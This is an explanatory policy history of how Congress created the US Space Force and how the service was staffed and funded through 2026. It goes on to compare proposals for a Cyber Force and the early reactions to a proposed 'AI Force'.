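In the House, Mike Rogers and Jim Cooper proposed their Space Corps again. The chairman's draft of the defence bill left it out, so they added it by amendment when the Armed Services Committee debated the bill in June. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Adam Smith, the Washington Democrat who now chaired the committee, and Michael Turner, who had fought the Space Corps in 2017, supported the amendment. The House version would have explicitly created a new service, led by a commandant who would join the Joint Chiefs immediately. Under that version, the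 department would have sent Congress a detailed plan by 1 February 2020 and moved people into the corps between January 2021 and December 2023.

The table compares the three proposals with the law Congress passed in December. Most details of the proposals come from the Congressional Research Service's *Military Space Reform* (2019) and from CSIS.

| | Administration | Senate | House | Final law |
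|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Space Force | Space Force | Space Corps | Space Force |
| Explicitly a new service | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Head | Chief of staff | Commander | Commandant | Chief of space operations |
| Seat on the Joint Chiefs | Immediately | After one year | Immediately | After one year |
| New senior civilian posts | Under secretary of the Air Force for space | Assistant secretary of defense for space policy and a Senate-confirmed acquisition official | None | Assistant secretary of the Air Force for space acquisition, among others |
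| New positions | Military and civilian | None | None | No new military positions |
| Army and Navy space units | Included | Excluded | Department to report on transferring them | Not included |
| First-year money authorized | $72.4 million | $72.4 million | $15 million | $72.4 million |

The Senate passed its defence bill on 27 June by 86 votes to 8. The House passed its own on 12 July by 220 votes to 197, compared with 344 to 81 for the bill that contained the first Space Corps proposal. The 2019 House bill also contained provisions to block a new low-yield nuclear warhead and overturn Trump's policy on transgender troops, so the narrow result is poor evidence that members had turned against a space service.

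### The deal with paid parental leave

On 17 September the House took up the Senate's bill and replaced the text with its own, so that a conference committee could negotiate a compromise. Paid leave for federal workers became part of the bargaining over the Space Force.

House Democrats wanted federal employees to get twelve weeks of paid leave after the birth or adoption of a child. At the time, they could take only unpaid leave. The Space Force was the White House's top priority in the talks, according to a Washington Post report summarised by the Association of Defense Communities. WHYY's *Paid parental leave* quotes Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, as saying, "The president wanted a Space Force. We wanted parental leave." On 6 December the Associated Press (2019) reported, with confirmation from aides in both parties, that negotiators were close to trading paid leave for the Space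 Force.

WHYY added that whether it was a trade "depends on who you ask". The White House presented both measures as victories for Trump. Its *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding the National Defense Authorization Act* (2019) listed paid leave among his priorities, and his daughter Ivanka Trump, a White House adviser, had campaigned for it.

The aides' accounts and Pelosi's remark are good evidence of a trade, but Democrats gave up less than "trade" suggests. The House, which they controlled, had already voted for a Space Corps. They could still have refused to include a space service in the final bill, as negotiators did in 2017, which gave them leverage. Congressional Republicans conceded more. Many had opposed the new benefit, and the Senate's bill did not include it, according to the Sun Journal.

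Fortune (2019) reported that Democrats also accepted a smaller benefit than they had wanted, one that excluded paid leave to care for sick spouses or parents. The benefit covered about 2.1 million federal employees and took effect on 1 October 2020.

The negotiators published their agreement, known as the conference report, on 9 December. Smith said it allowed the creation of a Space Force without giving the administration "a blank check". The House approved it by 377 to 48 on 11 December and the Senate by 86 to 8 on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2020 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020). As in 2017, members were voting on the whole defence bill.

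### The Space Force Act

The United States Space Force Act is Subtitle D of Title IX of the NDAA, which became Public Law 116-92. It has eleven sections, 951 to 961.

Section 952 combines the Senate's approach with the administration's. It begins with a sentence from the Senate bill: "The Air Force Space Command is hereby redesignated as the United States Space Force". It then adds the administration's key sentence to Title 10 of the U.S. Code, establishing the Space Force "as an armed force within the Department of the Air Force" (*The United States Space Force*, 2019). That addition settled the question Johnson had raised. Because only Congress could remove those words, a president or secretary of defense could no longer treat the Space Force as a renamed part of the Air Force.

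The Space Force received its own chapter of Title 10, chapter 908, with three sections. Only the section on the service's chief was entirely new. To establish the service, Congress rewrote the section on Air Force Space Command that it had passed as part of the 2017 compromise. The section on officers' careers in space dates from December 2001, the year of the Rumsfeld Commission's report.

The Act requires the Space Force to provide "freedom of operation" in space and "prompt and sustained space operations". Congress left out two phrases the administration had asked for: "offensive and defensive" operations, and "independent military options" for national leaders. The omission probably made little practical difference, since the Act does not limit the service to defence.

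#### The chief of space operations

Congress called the head of the service the chief of space operations, a title that appeared in none of the three proposals and resembles that of the Navy's senior officer, the chief of naval operations. The president chooses the chief, a four-star general, and the Senate must confirm them. The term is four years, but the president can dismiss the chief at any time. The Act required the chief to come from the generals of the Air Force because the Space Force did not yet have any.

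The U.S. Code places the Space Force's chief under the "authority, direction, and control" of the secretary of the Air Force, who must approve the service's plans before the chief can carry them out. The chief does not report to the Air Force's senior general. Congress rejected the Senate's proposal to require that during the first year.

The Act accepted the Senate's delay in giving the head of the Space Force a seat on the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chief would become a member only on 20 December 2020, one year after the Act took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, membership would let the chief give military advice to the president without going through the Air Force, after informing the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It would also let the chief make recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary of defense.

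General John Raymond already led both Air Force Space Command and Space Command, and two temporary provisions made it possible for him to lead the new service while keeping Space Command. One let the commander of Air Force Space Command become chief of space operations without a new Senate vote. The other let the secretary of defense authorize the chief to lead Space Command for up to one year.

#### Buying satellites

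Congress also changed how the Air Force bought satellites, in ways the administration had not requested. It upgraded an existing post to create a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary of the Air Force for space acquisition and integration. The assistant secretary was to become the department's senior buyer of space systems, according to SpaceNews. Until then, Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, had been responsible for both aircraft and satellites.

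The assistant secretary also chairs a new Space Force Acquisition Council. Its members include the chief of space operations, the commander of Space Command and the director of the National Reconnaissance Office. The council brought the officials who buy military satellites together with those who buy spy satellites, although the National Reconnaissance Office stayed outside the Space Force. The law, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Space Force Acquisition Council*, requires the council to meet at least once a month and to report to Congress every quarter until early 2025. The council and the upgraded post both came from the Senate bill.

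#### People, pay and bases

The Act told the secretary of the Air Force to assign members of the Air Force to the Space Force but did not authorize "additional military billets" (positions for service members), so the secretary had to staff the new service from the troops Congress had already authorized for the Air Force. The NDAA set an end strength of 332,800 for the Air Force and none for the Space Force. About 3,400 officers and 6,200 enlisted members were eligible to join when Trump signed the law, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Established as Trump Signs NDAA*.

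The Space Force's headquarters could still need extra staff despite the ban. Any officer who moved there from other work left a gap in the Air Force, so part of the cost that the CBO had estimated would take the form of work the Air Force could no longer do. The ban allowed additional civilian employees, whom the Senate's version would have ruled out.

Congress avoided most of the changes to other laws that the administration had drafted by including Section 958, which treated members of the Space Force as members of the Air Force under laws on pay, benefits, retirement and other matters unless the Act provided otherwise. A satellite operator assigned to the Space Force therefore kept the same salary and pension rights, even though the laws on pay did not yet mention the Space Force. The same rule applied to civilian employees. The section also allowed the Space Force to enlist people and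 appoint officers in the same way as the other services.

The Act did not authorize or require the Air Force to move any base. The secretary had eighteen months to carry out most of its provisions, and he and the chief had to brief Congress every 60 days until March 2023. Congress has amended the law several times since.

### What the administration did not get

Trump got a separate armed force, the name he wanted for it, and a four-star chief. The administration did not get the under secretary for space it wanted. Instead, it got an assistant secretary, a lower-ranking official whose main job was acquisition. The new chapter did not include a vice chief, a separate system for hiring and paying civilians, or an exemption from limits on staff numbers.

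Congress also left the Army's and Navy's space units where they were. Defense Daily's *Air Force Space Command to Become U.S. Space Force* reported that the Space Force would involve only Air Force assets for the foreseeable future. The administration had wanted to transfer specialists from all the services, but the Act let the secretary of the Air Force assign only Air Force personnel.

The Space Force started with the people, bases and programmes of Air Force Space Command, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Appropriators Fund Space Force, But Modestly* fairly described it as "essentially a renaming" of that command. But the new service was legally the Air Force's equal, not part of it as the command had been. A year later it would also get a seat on the Joint Chiefs, to which the command had no right.

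### The first appropriation

The NDAA authorized the full $72.4 million that the administration had requested for the Space Force, but the defence appropriations act for fiscal year 2020 provided only $40 million. SpaceNews pointed out that the appropriators made the final decision on funding.

The Senate Appropriations Committee gave two reasons for the cut. Congress had scaled back the "large bureaucracy" in the original proposal, and both laws had been late. Trump signed the NDAA almost twelve weeks into the fiscal year. If the department had planned to spend the money evenly over the year, the delay alone would explain about $16 million of the $32.4 million cut. The smaller organisation or caution about the department's plans would explain the rest. Congress also asked for more detailed spending plans.

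The $40 million was for operating the new organisation, not for satellites or launches. Congress provided about $14 billion for unclassified military space programmes in the same year, most of which would have continued without a Space Force.

### From the first speech to the law

On 20 December 2019, a little over 21 months after he first mentioned a Space Force in public, Trump signed the NDAA that created the first new armed service since 1947. The administration had taken about eleven and a half months to send Congress a bill, and Congress took less than ten months to pass it. The House could reuse much of a proposal it had approved in 2017. Months in the table are rounded to one decimal place.

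| Date | Step | Months since previous step | Months since speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2018 | Trump suggests a Space Force in his speech at Miramar | – | 0 |
| 18 June 2018 | Trump tells the Department of Defense to begin the process | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 August 2018 | The department publishes its plan | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 19 February 2019 | Trump signs Space Policy Directive-4 | 6.4 | 11.3 |
| 28 February 2019 | The administration's bill reaches Congress | 0.3 | 11.6 |
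| 27 June 2019 | The Senate passes its version | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| 12 July 2019 | The House passes its version | 0.5 | 16.0 |
| 9 December 2019 | Negotiators publish the conference report | 4.9 | 20.9 |
| 11 December 2019 | The House approves the final bill | 0.1 | 21.0 |
| 17 December 2019 | The Senate approves the final bill | 0.2 | 21.2 |
| 20 December 2019 | Trump signs the law, creating the Space Force | 0.1 | 21.3 |

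## How the Department of the Air Force built the new service, 2020 to 2026

When Trump signed the law in December 2019, the Space Force had one member, its chief, and no working procedure for enlisting anyone else. Over the next six years, the Department of the Air Force built up the service, moving in more than 10,000 of its own people and a few hundred from the Army and Navy. Congress repeatedly amended the law during that time to accommodate the new service.

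### From assignment to transfer

The department began planning before the law passed. It formed a task force three days after Trump signed Space Policy Directive-4 in February 2019, and its leaders approved a work plan a month later. On the day Trump signed the law, Barbara Barrett, the secretary of the Air Force, renamed Air Force Space Command and assigned everyone in it to the Space Force. SpacePolicyOnline's *Space Force Gearing Up* put the number at 16,000 airmen and civilians.

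Air Force personnel assigned to the Space Force did not become members of it. The Department of the Air Force's *Comprehensive Plan for the Organizational Structure of the U.S. Space Force* (2020) compares the assignment to a posting at the State Department, during which an airman remains an airman. To transfer, service members had to resign their commission or end their enlistment, then join the Space Force. Before accepting transfers, the department had to work out how the new service would pay and promote its members and keep their records. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that General John Raymond was still the only member in March 2020.

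The department moved units in the same way. In 2020 it chose 23 more Air Force units, with about 1,840 positions, to join the Space Force. The troops in those units stayed in the Air Force for the time being, according to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Space Force identifies USAF missions for transfer to newest service*.

The first large group of airmen began to transfer on 1 September 2020. The Washington Times (2020) reported that more than 8,500 people had applied to join the Space Force and that the transfers started with 2,410 space operators. The administration had asked Congress for authority to transfer people without their consent, but the department relied on volunteers. Space operators still had little choice, because their jobs would no longer exist in the Air Force. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force selects 2.4k space operators for transfer beginning Sept. 1* said that those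 who declined could retrain for another career, apply to the reserves, or leave the military.

The Space Force headquarters started with 160 positions and 40 people on loan. For the first year or so, the Air Force's staff kept most of the responsibility for organising, training and equipping the space units. The department planned an eventual headquarters of fewer than 800, below the 1,000 to 2,600 that the Congressional Budget Office had assumed.

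### Where the Space Force's people came from

The Government Accountability Office's July 2026 review, *Space Force*, has the most complete count of the transfers. Its table runs from the service's founding to the end of fiscal year 2025.

| Origin | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Space Command | 5,035 | 3,368 | 8,403 |
| Other Air Force space work | 1,546 | 643 | 2,189 |
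| Army satellite payload planning and management | 302 | 200 | 502 |
| Army Joint Tactical Ground Stations | 90 | 7 | 97 |
| Navy Narrowband Satellite System | 17 | 59 | 76 |
| Navy Communications Satellite Program Office | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Space Development Agency | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Growth beyond transfers | 2,995 | 1,043 | 4,038 |
| **Total in fiscal year 2025** | **9,985** | **5,407** | **15,392** |

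The Air Force supplied about 93 per cent of the 11,354 people who transferred. The number who transferred from Air Force Space Command was only about half the number Barrett had assigned on the first day. Most of those who did not transfer probably worked in support jobs, such as nursing and public affairs, which the department had decided to leave in the Air Force.

The Army and Navy together transferred 695 people to the Space Force, most of whom worked on military communications satellites. The Army's Joint Tactical Ground Stations, which receive satellite warnings of missile launches, also moved to the new service. The department had wanted to take over every space unit that did not exclusively support one service's own missions. But it needed authorization from Congress, and did not expect Army and Navy members to start transferring until fiscal year 2022.

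### One secretary, two services

Title 10 gives the secretary of the Air Force the same legal responsibility for both services, and the department presents their budgets together. In April 2026 it requested $338.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to the U.S. Space Force. The Space Force's share was $71.1 billion, and the other $267.7 billion was for the Air Force.

The secretary's civilian staff also control satellite purchases. In the first half of 2026 the Space Force regrouped its programmes under nine "portfolio acquisition executives". These executives report to the assistant secretary for space acquisition, who reports to the secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The chief of space operations is not in that reporting chain.

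The Space Force has no uniformed doctors, lawyers, military police or firefighters of its own. Its military members work in space operations, intelligence, cyber operations, engineering and acquisition. The Air Force provides almost everything else under an agreement that the two service chiefs signed in May 2021. In fiscal year 2025, the Air Force assigned 7,296 people to support the Space Force, nearly one for every two people that service employed. Air Force instructors also help train new enlisted Guardians at Air Force bases.

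This arrangement is the main reason the Space Force could stay small. In 2020 the department estimated that the arrangement would save the new service as many as 7,500 positions. But it also makes the Space Force dependent on the Air Force's priorities, because the department decides how many support staff the Space Force gets. GAO found that the Air Force had filled only 78 per cent of the support positions the Space Force needed. At one launch site, staff shortages had closed one of six fire stations, and officials said that covering a launch left the rest of the base vulnerable.

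Space Force officials told GAO that they had little part in the department's decisions about this support. Air Force Materiel Command, which manages the support, had unsuccessfully asked for more money and people. The two services renewed their agreement in October 2024 without major changes.

### Amendments to the law

Congress added the Space Force to Title 10's definition of the "armed forces" in the founding act, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10* (2020) show. But many other laws list the services by name, and Congress took years to update them. Title 5, which covers federal employees, did not include the Space Force among the armed forces until 1 January 2021, according to Justia's copy of the code. Title 10's definition of a "general officer" left out the Space Force until December 2023, although the service had had generals for four years. These delays did little harm, because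 Guardians counted as members of the Air Force in such cases under the founding act.

Congress filled in much of the service's basic structure in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which established a "Regular Space Force" for full-time members and set out the duties of the chief's headquarters staff. The act also removed the duty to "deter aggression" and the requirement that space operations be "prompt and sustained" from the service's mission, according to the U.S. Code.

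#### Full-time and part-time service

Congress made a larger change in December 2023, when it passed the Space Force Personnel Management Act as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024. The Air Force keeps its full-time regulars and part-time reservists in separate components. The Act allows the Space Force to combine full-time and part-time Guardians in one component, with the same system of assignments and promotions, so that they can move between the two kinds of work without changing organisation. Full-time service is called "sustained duty" and counts as active duty, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the code. Once the secretary of the Air Force certifies that the new system is ready, the separate category of Regular Space Force will disappear from the law.

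The same Act let the department bring in Air Force Reserve members, but only with their consent. The Space Force expected up to 400 full-time and 812 part-time reservists to transfer, starting in fiscal year 2026. It planned to use the part-timers mostly for training, headquarters work and other jobs that need specialist experience.

#### The Air National Guard

Moving the Air National Guard's space units into the Space Force caused more trouble. Guard units belong to the states and normally serve under their governors, although the president can call them into federal service. When the department asked Congress in 2024 to allow the transfer, governors of both parties objected. Federal law usually requires a governor's approval for such a change to a Guard unit, and the governors feared that an exception would make it easier to take other units.

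Congress ordered the transfer anyway, in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. Members who did not want to join the Space Force would get retraining and a new assignment in an Air Force reserve component. The Space Force took over the Guard's space missions on 1 October 2025, almost six years after its founding, and expected about 200 full-time and 350 part-time members to follow. The department had moved far more people out of its own Air Force units without a comparable dispute.

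### Staffing

In 2017, the White House and the Air Force's leaders warned that a space service would create too much bureaucracy. GAO's criticisms in 2026 were mostly about having too few people and not knowing how many the service needed.

The Space Force had filled about 13,500 of the 18,000 positions it said it needed in 2025, a shortfall of 25 per cent, Defense One (2026) reported. Its total staff was higher because some people were in training or working for other military organisations. GAO's figures suggest that shortfalls in funding and hiring contributed about equally to the gap, as the service had funding for 87 per cent of the positions and had filled 86 per cent of those. The shortage was worst, at 54 per cent, in the new offices that represent the Space Force at the combatant commands.

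The estimate of 18,000 is doubtful because some units still used staffing requirements from Air Force Space Command. By early 2025, an Air Force agency had reassessed only five units. It cut one unit's requirement by 25 per cent and raised another's by 48 per cent, but the total for all five barely changed, from 1,252 people to 1,250. Although five units are too few to judge the whole service, the result suggests that part of the problem is how positions are distributed among units, rather than how many there are.

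Training limited the Space Force's growth more than recruiting did. The service had met its recruiting goals every year, and officials said more people wanted to join than it could accept, according to Federal News Network's *Space Force doesn’t know how many personnel it needs, watchdog finds* (2026). But it relied on the Air Force for training space and instructors. Officials at the Space Force's training command thought they could double the number of enlisted trainees by using contractors and temporary buildings. Leaders hoped to double the number of uniformed Guardians over ten years, but GAO found it unclear how the service would train so many.

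Civilian staff were harder to find and keep. About two in five civilian jobs required a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and private space companies paid more. The Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce made the shortage worse. By the service's count, 14 per cent of its civilians left in 2025 through early retirement and resignation programmes, and GAO's staffing figures do not yet reflect most of those departures. A hiring freeze made the posts hard to refill. By mid-2026 the service was trying to hire 100 civilians a month, according to Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, whom the Senate confirmed as chief of space operations in August.

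The Space Force also relied on contractors. It could only estimate their number, using what it spent on them and the hours they likely worked. By that estimate, it had the equivalent of 17,100 full-time contractors in 2025, more than its military and civilian staff combined.

GAO recommended that the Space Force develop its own method for working out how many people it needs, count its contractors properly and write a long-term workforce plan, and that the two services review the support agreement. The Department of Defense accepted all four recommendations. Officials had already drafted new methods for the first two, but said more urgent work had kept headquarters staff from writing the workforce plan.

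### Acquisition and duplication

Mike Rogers proposed a Space Corps in 2017 partly because satellite programmes were late and expensive, and the Space Force has not solved that problem. SatNews' *GAO Report Cites $11 Billion Cost Overruns and Launch Delivery Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that GAO's annual review of weapons programmes found $11 billion in cost overruns in the Space Force's portfolio, along with launch delays. The total does not show whether the Air Force would have managed the programmes better.

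Many of the civilians who left in 2025 had worked at Space Systems Command, the service's main buying organisation. Its leaders told GAO that they had paused staff development and other less urgent work, and expected this to slow the development of future systems. Pentagon officials insisted the departures had not hurt acquisition, according to Defense One's *Space Force scrambles to repair workforce as massive budget increase looms* (2026). Both accounts could be true for a while, because the command's leaders had protected the most urgent programmes first.

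GAO recommended that the Space Force tell other users how to get commercial space data that government bodies have already bought. Without that information, two offices could pay for the same data. The recommendation was still open in August 2026.

### A larger budget, and what the service inherited

| | Fiscal year 2020 | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $40 million, for operating the new organisation | $31.9 billion | $71.3 billion |
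| Authorized end strength | None of its own | 10,400 | 13,200 |

The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from the Congressional Research Service, whose total for the 2027 request is slightly higher than the department's. About $12.1 billion of that request depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. By August 2026 the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had supported the troop increase in their versions of the NDAA, but the chambers had not agreed on a final bill.

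Congress provided about $14 billion for unclassified military space programmes in 2020. By 2026, spending had slightly more than doubled to $31.9 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Comparing the 2026 figure with the new service's initial $40 million budget overstates the growth, because that budget left out satellites, launches and most salaries. The Air Force's end strength included Space Force troops until fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

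The Space Force therefore began with an existing organisation, budget and workforce. Transfers account for nearly three quarters of its 2025 staff, and more than half of its staff came from Air Force Space Command alone. The command brought working satellites, bases and the general who already ran it. Even so, more than eight months passed before the first large group of airmen could join, and the service was still borrowing thousands of support staff from the Air Force six years later. The Pentagon had several AI offices in September 2026, but no AI command of similar size that Congress could rename in the same way.

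## The Cyber Force proposal and the first arguments over an AI Force, to September 2026

When Trump announced the AI Force, some members of Congress were already trying to create a Cyber Force, a separate service for operations on computer networks. Its supporters had still not persuaded Congress, although they could point to an existing combatant command, thousands of trained specialists and a detailed plan, which is more than an AI service would start with.

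### The Cyber Force proposals

In 2009 the Department of Defense declared cyberspace a "domain", or field of military operations, alongside land, sea, air and space. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command the same year, and in 2016 Congress authorized it as a full combatant command. The command depends on people from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, who serve in the Cyber Mission Force. In 2018 the force had 133 teams and about 6,200 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026).

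Supporters of a Cyber Force argue that this arrangement leaves nobody responsible for preparing cyber troops. Each of the four services has its own standards and promotion rules, and each has a main job other than cyber operations. A separate service could set its own pay, appoint experts directly as officers and let people spend their whole careers in the field.

Congress has mostly responded by asking for studies. In 2024 both the House and the Senate defence bills called for one, according to Price's public radio report, *Why Congress is pondering whether to create another military branch* (2024). Congress directed the National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, to study a separate cyber service, according to KSL's *A new service branch could be joining the US Armed Forces family* (2026).

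The most detailed public plan came from outside the government. In August 2025 CSIS and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research institute in Washington, launched a Commission on Cyber Force Generation and asked it how to organise a new service. Congress had given the Rumsfeld Commission a more open task in 1999, to compare several arrangements for space. The cyber commission's support for a new service is therefore weak evidence that the country needs one, but its outline, published on 3 June 2026, gives a good idea of what one would involve.

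The commission proposed about 20,000 active-duty members, roughly twice the Space Force's authorized strength, plus 6,000 civilians and up to 5,000 members of a new Cyber National Guard. All the uniformed members would be commissioned or warrant officers. According to the legislative site Legis1, critics replied that a service with no enlisted members would have more trouble training its own technical staff and face more competition for officers and civilians. The commission said Congress could either place the service in the Department of the Army or create a new department for it, which the commission thought would take "significant time and resources".

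*Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (Stassis, 2026) reports that setting up the service would cost an estimated $10 billion to $11 billion and take at least a year. As with early estimates for the Space Force, it is unclear how much of this would be new spending. The department had already requested $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations in fiscal year 2027, and some of that would presumably move to the new service. The Congressional Research Service also mentions estimates that a cyber service would cost up to $20 billion a year to run and take up to 18 months to begin operations.

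Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, tried to add a Cyber Force to the Senate's NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Her amendment would have put it in the Department of the Army, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Push for Separate 'Cyber Force' Builds, but Questions Remain*. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the amendment by 14 votes to 13, Legis1 reported. The headline of Novelly (2026), *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*, overstates the defeat, since the vote took place in committee. The committee also advanced provisions to examine Cyber Command's role and resources.

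In the House, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a very different Cyber Force, modeled on the Coast Guard, an armed service that belongs to the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime and can move to the Navy in war. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ogles, 2026) would place the Cyber Force within Homeland Security and let the president transfer it to the Department of the Air Force. Its main peacetime job would be to protect American networks, including those that run power, water and other essential services. Some of its members could carry out warrants and make arrests for crimes in cyberspace, and its commandant could issue security rules for certain companies.

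Ogles asked for only $25 million in the first year, all of it for planning, and his amendment would have barred any money for operations until Congress passed another authorization. His amendment is the closest of the Cyber Force proposals to what Trump described in September, because it combines an armed service with the power to investigate crime. Trump wanted the AI Force to look for wrongdoing, and neither Gillibrand's amendment nor the commission's outline centred on police work.

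Congress had enacted neither amendment by the time of Trump's post. In August the Congressional Research Service was still listing basic questions for lawmakers, such as whether a cyber service would need its own civilian secretary and whether its chief would join the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

### The Pentagon's objections

The Department of Defense chose to strengthen Cyber Command instead. Under a plan called Cybercom 2.0, the existing services would keep their central role in supplying cyber troops, and the command would gain some "service-like" powers. Work began in late 2024, after Congress had repeatedly demanded studies of the military's shortage of skilled and ready cyber troops. The department approved a revised version in 2025, according to an article in Lawfare. The article criticises officials and experts for treating the plan and a new service as alternatives. It adds that many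 supporters of Cybercom 2.0 present it as faster and more efficient and overlook its flaws.

Several former Cyber Command officials share the department's preference. They argue that the existing teams already adapt quickly, and that moving everyone into a new service would disrupt them when the country most needs them ready. Other opponents worry about separating cyber specialists from the forces they support. An army division or fleet that needed urgent help might have to wait for another service to send it. Cyber work could also become more isolated from related specialties such as electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio.

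The Space Force's slow transfers and lasting reliance on Air Force support staff partly justify the worry about disruption. In *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, advocates Lonergan and Montgomery (2026) answer a different complaint. They write that too much of the debate treats a new service as a judgment on Cyber Command's performance. This is fair, since a service would take over recruiting and training while the command continued to direct operations.

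Some sceptics doubt that better training requires a new service. The Stimson Center's *Three Questions We Should Ask About an Independent US Cyber Force* points out that soldiers and Marines in several occupations already learn the basics at the same school, with some separate instruction for each service. The Pentagon could extend that approach without asking Congress for a new branch.

The department's opposition might not last if Trump wanted a Cyber Force. It dropped similar objections to the Space Corps after he ordered it to start work on a Space Force.

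### Reactions to Trump's post

Trump's announcement surprised his own advisers, according to Curi's Axios report, *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (2026). Four technology industry representatives told Politico anonymously on the day of the announcement that few companies had heard about the plan beforehand. "Nobody knows what the idea even is," one of them said (quoted in Slashdot's *Tech Industry Scratches Its Head Over Trump's 'AI Force' Proposal*, 2026). Another could not tell whether the new body would write regulations or promote the industry.

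An industry representative also told Politico that Trump might be passing over civilian regulators to "use the Pentagon to try and dominate" AI, as the journalist Klippenstein (2026) quotes in *Trump Announces New "AI Force"*. The fear rested mostly on the comparison with the Space Force, because Trump had also promised not to hinder the industry. But companies had reason to take it seriously, because Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had been the public face of a dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year. Curi thought Michael would be "an easy fit" to lead an AI Force based in the Pentagon.

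Others in the industry saw something to gain. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which is aligned with the industry, told Politico that an AI Force's only job should be to keep the field open to competitors and free of onerous regulation. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the AI hardware company Extropic, wanted it to issue contracts for defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats, with the work subject to security clearances and export controls. They wanted different things from the government, but both could welcome the announcement because Trump had said so little about the force.

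Representative Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, backed the idea and warned that China was moving fast. He praised the proposal for an "AI Force Czar" and talked about speeding up innovation. He was endorsing a coordinator who removes obstacles, which does not commit him to voting for a new branch of the armed forces. His support for a new branch would matter a good deal because his committee would help draft any law creating one.

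Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Fox News that AI affects "so many different agencies" that someone at the White House needs to work across all of them. His office already advises the president on technology, so he had an interest in keeping the work there. His argument still has merit, because a military service could train AI specialists for the armed forces but would be badly placed to coordinate, for example, the departments that oversee medicine and banking.

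Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies saw the AI Force as a way to build expertise in the Defense Department and the rest of the government, according to Klippenstein. *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026), her July opinion article for the Washington Examiner, had already discussed Trump's plan for an AI talent reserve. A reserve or a civilian corps would suit her purpose better than a military service, which concentrates specialists in one organisation instead of spreading them across the government.

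The people Klippenstein quotes do not support his conclusion that a consensus had quickly formed in favour of a military body. McCormick spoke of a czar, Kratsios wanted a White House coordinator, and the industry representative was alarmed by the idea of Pentagon control. Philip Reiner, co-founder and chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, expressed the sharpest doubts.

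### A field of operations or a tool

Reiner told Defense One that the comparison with the Space Force was "the shape of an answer, but without the substance". He said the Space Force works because Congress can give it a doctrine, a budget and a personnel system, "but there's no equivalent for AI". The same story appeared on Defense One's sister site Nextgov as Graham (2026), *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'*.

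Taken literally, Reiner's argument is too strong, because Congress can give a budget and a personnel system to any body it creates, and the armed forces write most of their doctrine (the principles they fight by) themselves. It works better as a claim about purpose. The Space Force operates and defends satellites, and its budget, training and doctrine all follow from that. Nobody has identified a comparable set of operations for an AI service.

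The Department of Defense defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. People can use that capability on a ship, in an aircraft or in an accounts office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published in October, reported that the department counted 378 uses of AI across its organisations in February 2026, including recognising targets and finding objects in video. The department also uses AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to match people to jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. By May, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI tools, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

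These uses have little in common apart from the technology. A mechanic who uses software to predict an engine failure needs to know engines, and an intelligence analyst needs to know what a missile launcher looks like from above. If an AI service took over the specialists who build and maintain these tools, the other services would have to ask it for help with systems they use every day. Opponents of a Cyber Force already predict delays from this kind of dependence, and the delays would probably be worse with AI because so many more people use it.

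The best case for an AI service starts with cyberspace, which, like AI, is man-made and used by every service. The department nevertheless made cyberspace a domain, and by 2010 was describing it as equal in relevance to land, sea, air and space. It could in principle do the same for AI. A service does not need its own domain, since the Marine Corps fights on land, at sea and in the air. It does not need a monopoly on its equipment either, since the Army and Navy still fly aircraft even though Congress made the Air Force a separate service in 1947.

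Supporters could add that the existing services have not managed their AI specialists well. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier review with the same main title, found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. A service whose chief depended on those people would have a strong reason to count them, pay them properly and promote them. This is also the main argument for the Cyber Force, and it does not depend on whether AI is a domain.

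But the Air Force and the Marine Corps had operations of their own. By 1947 the Army's air arm had carried out long bombing campaigns far from any ground battle, and the Marines specialised in landing from the sea. An AI service might protect the military's AI models from theft and tampering, or attack an enemy's. Much of that work would take place on computer networks, so Cyber Command, or a future Cyber Force, would have a strong claim to it.

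On present evidence, AI is better understood as a tool that every service uses. That could change if the armed forces came to rely on AI systems that needed a large, specialised force to run and defend them. Even then, the campaign for an AI service could be slow, as the campaign for a Cyber Force has been. The Pentagon accepted cyberspace as a domain in 2009, and 17 years later Congress had not created a service for it.

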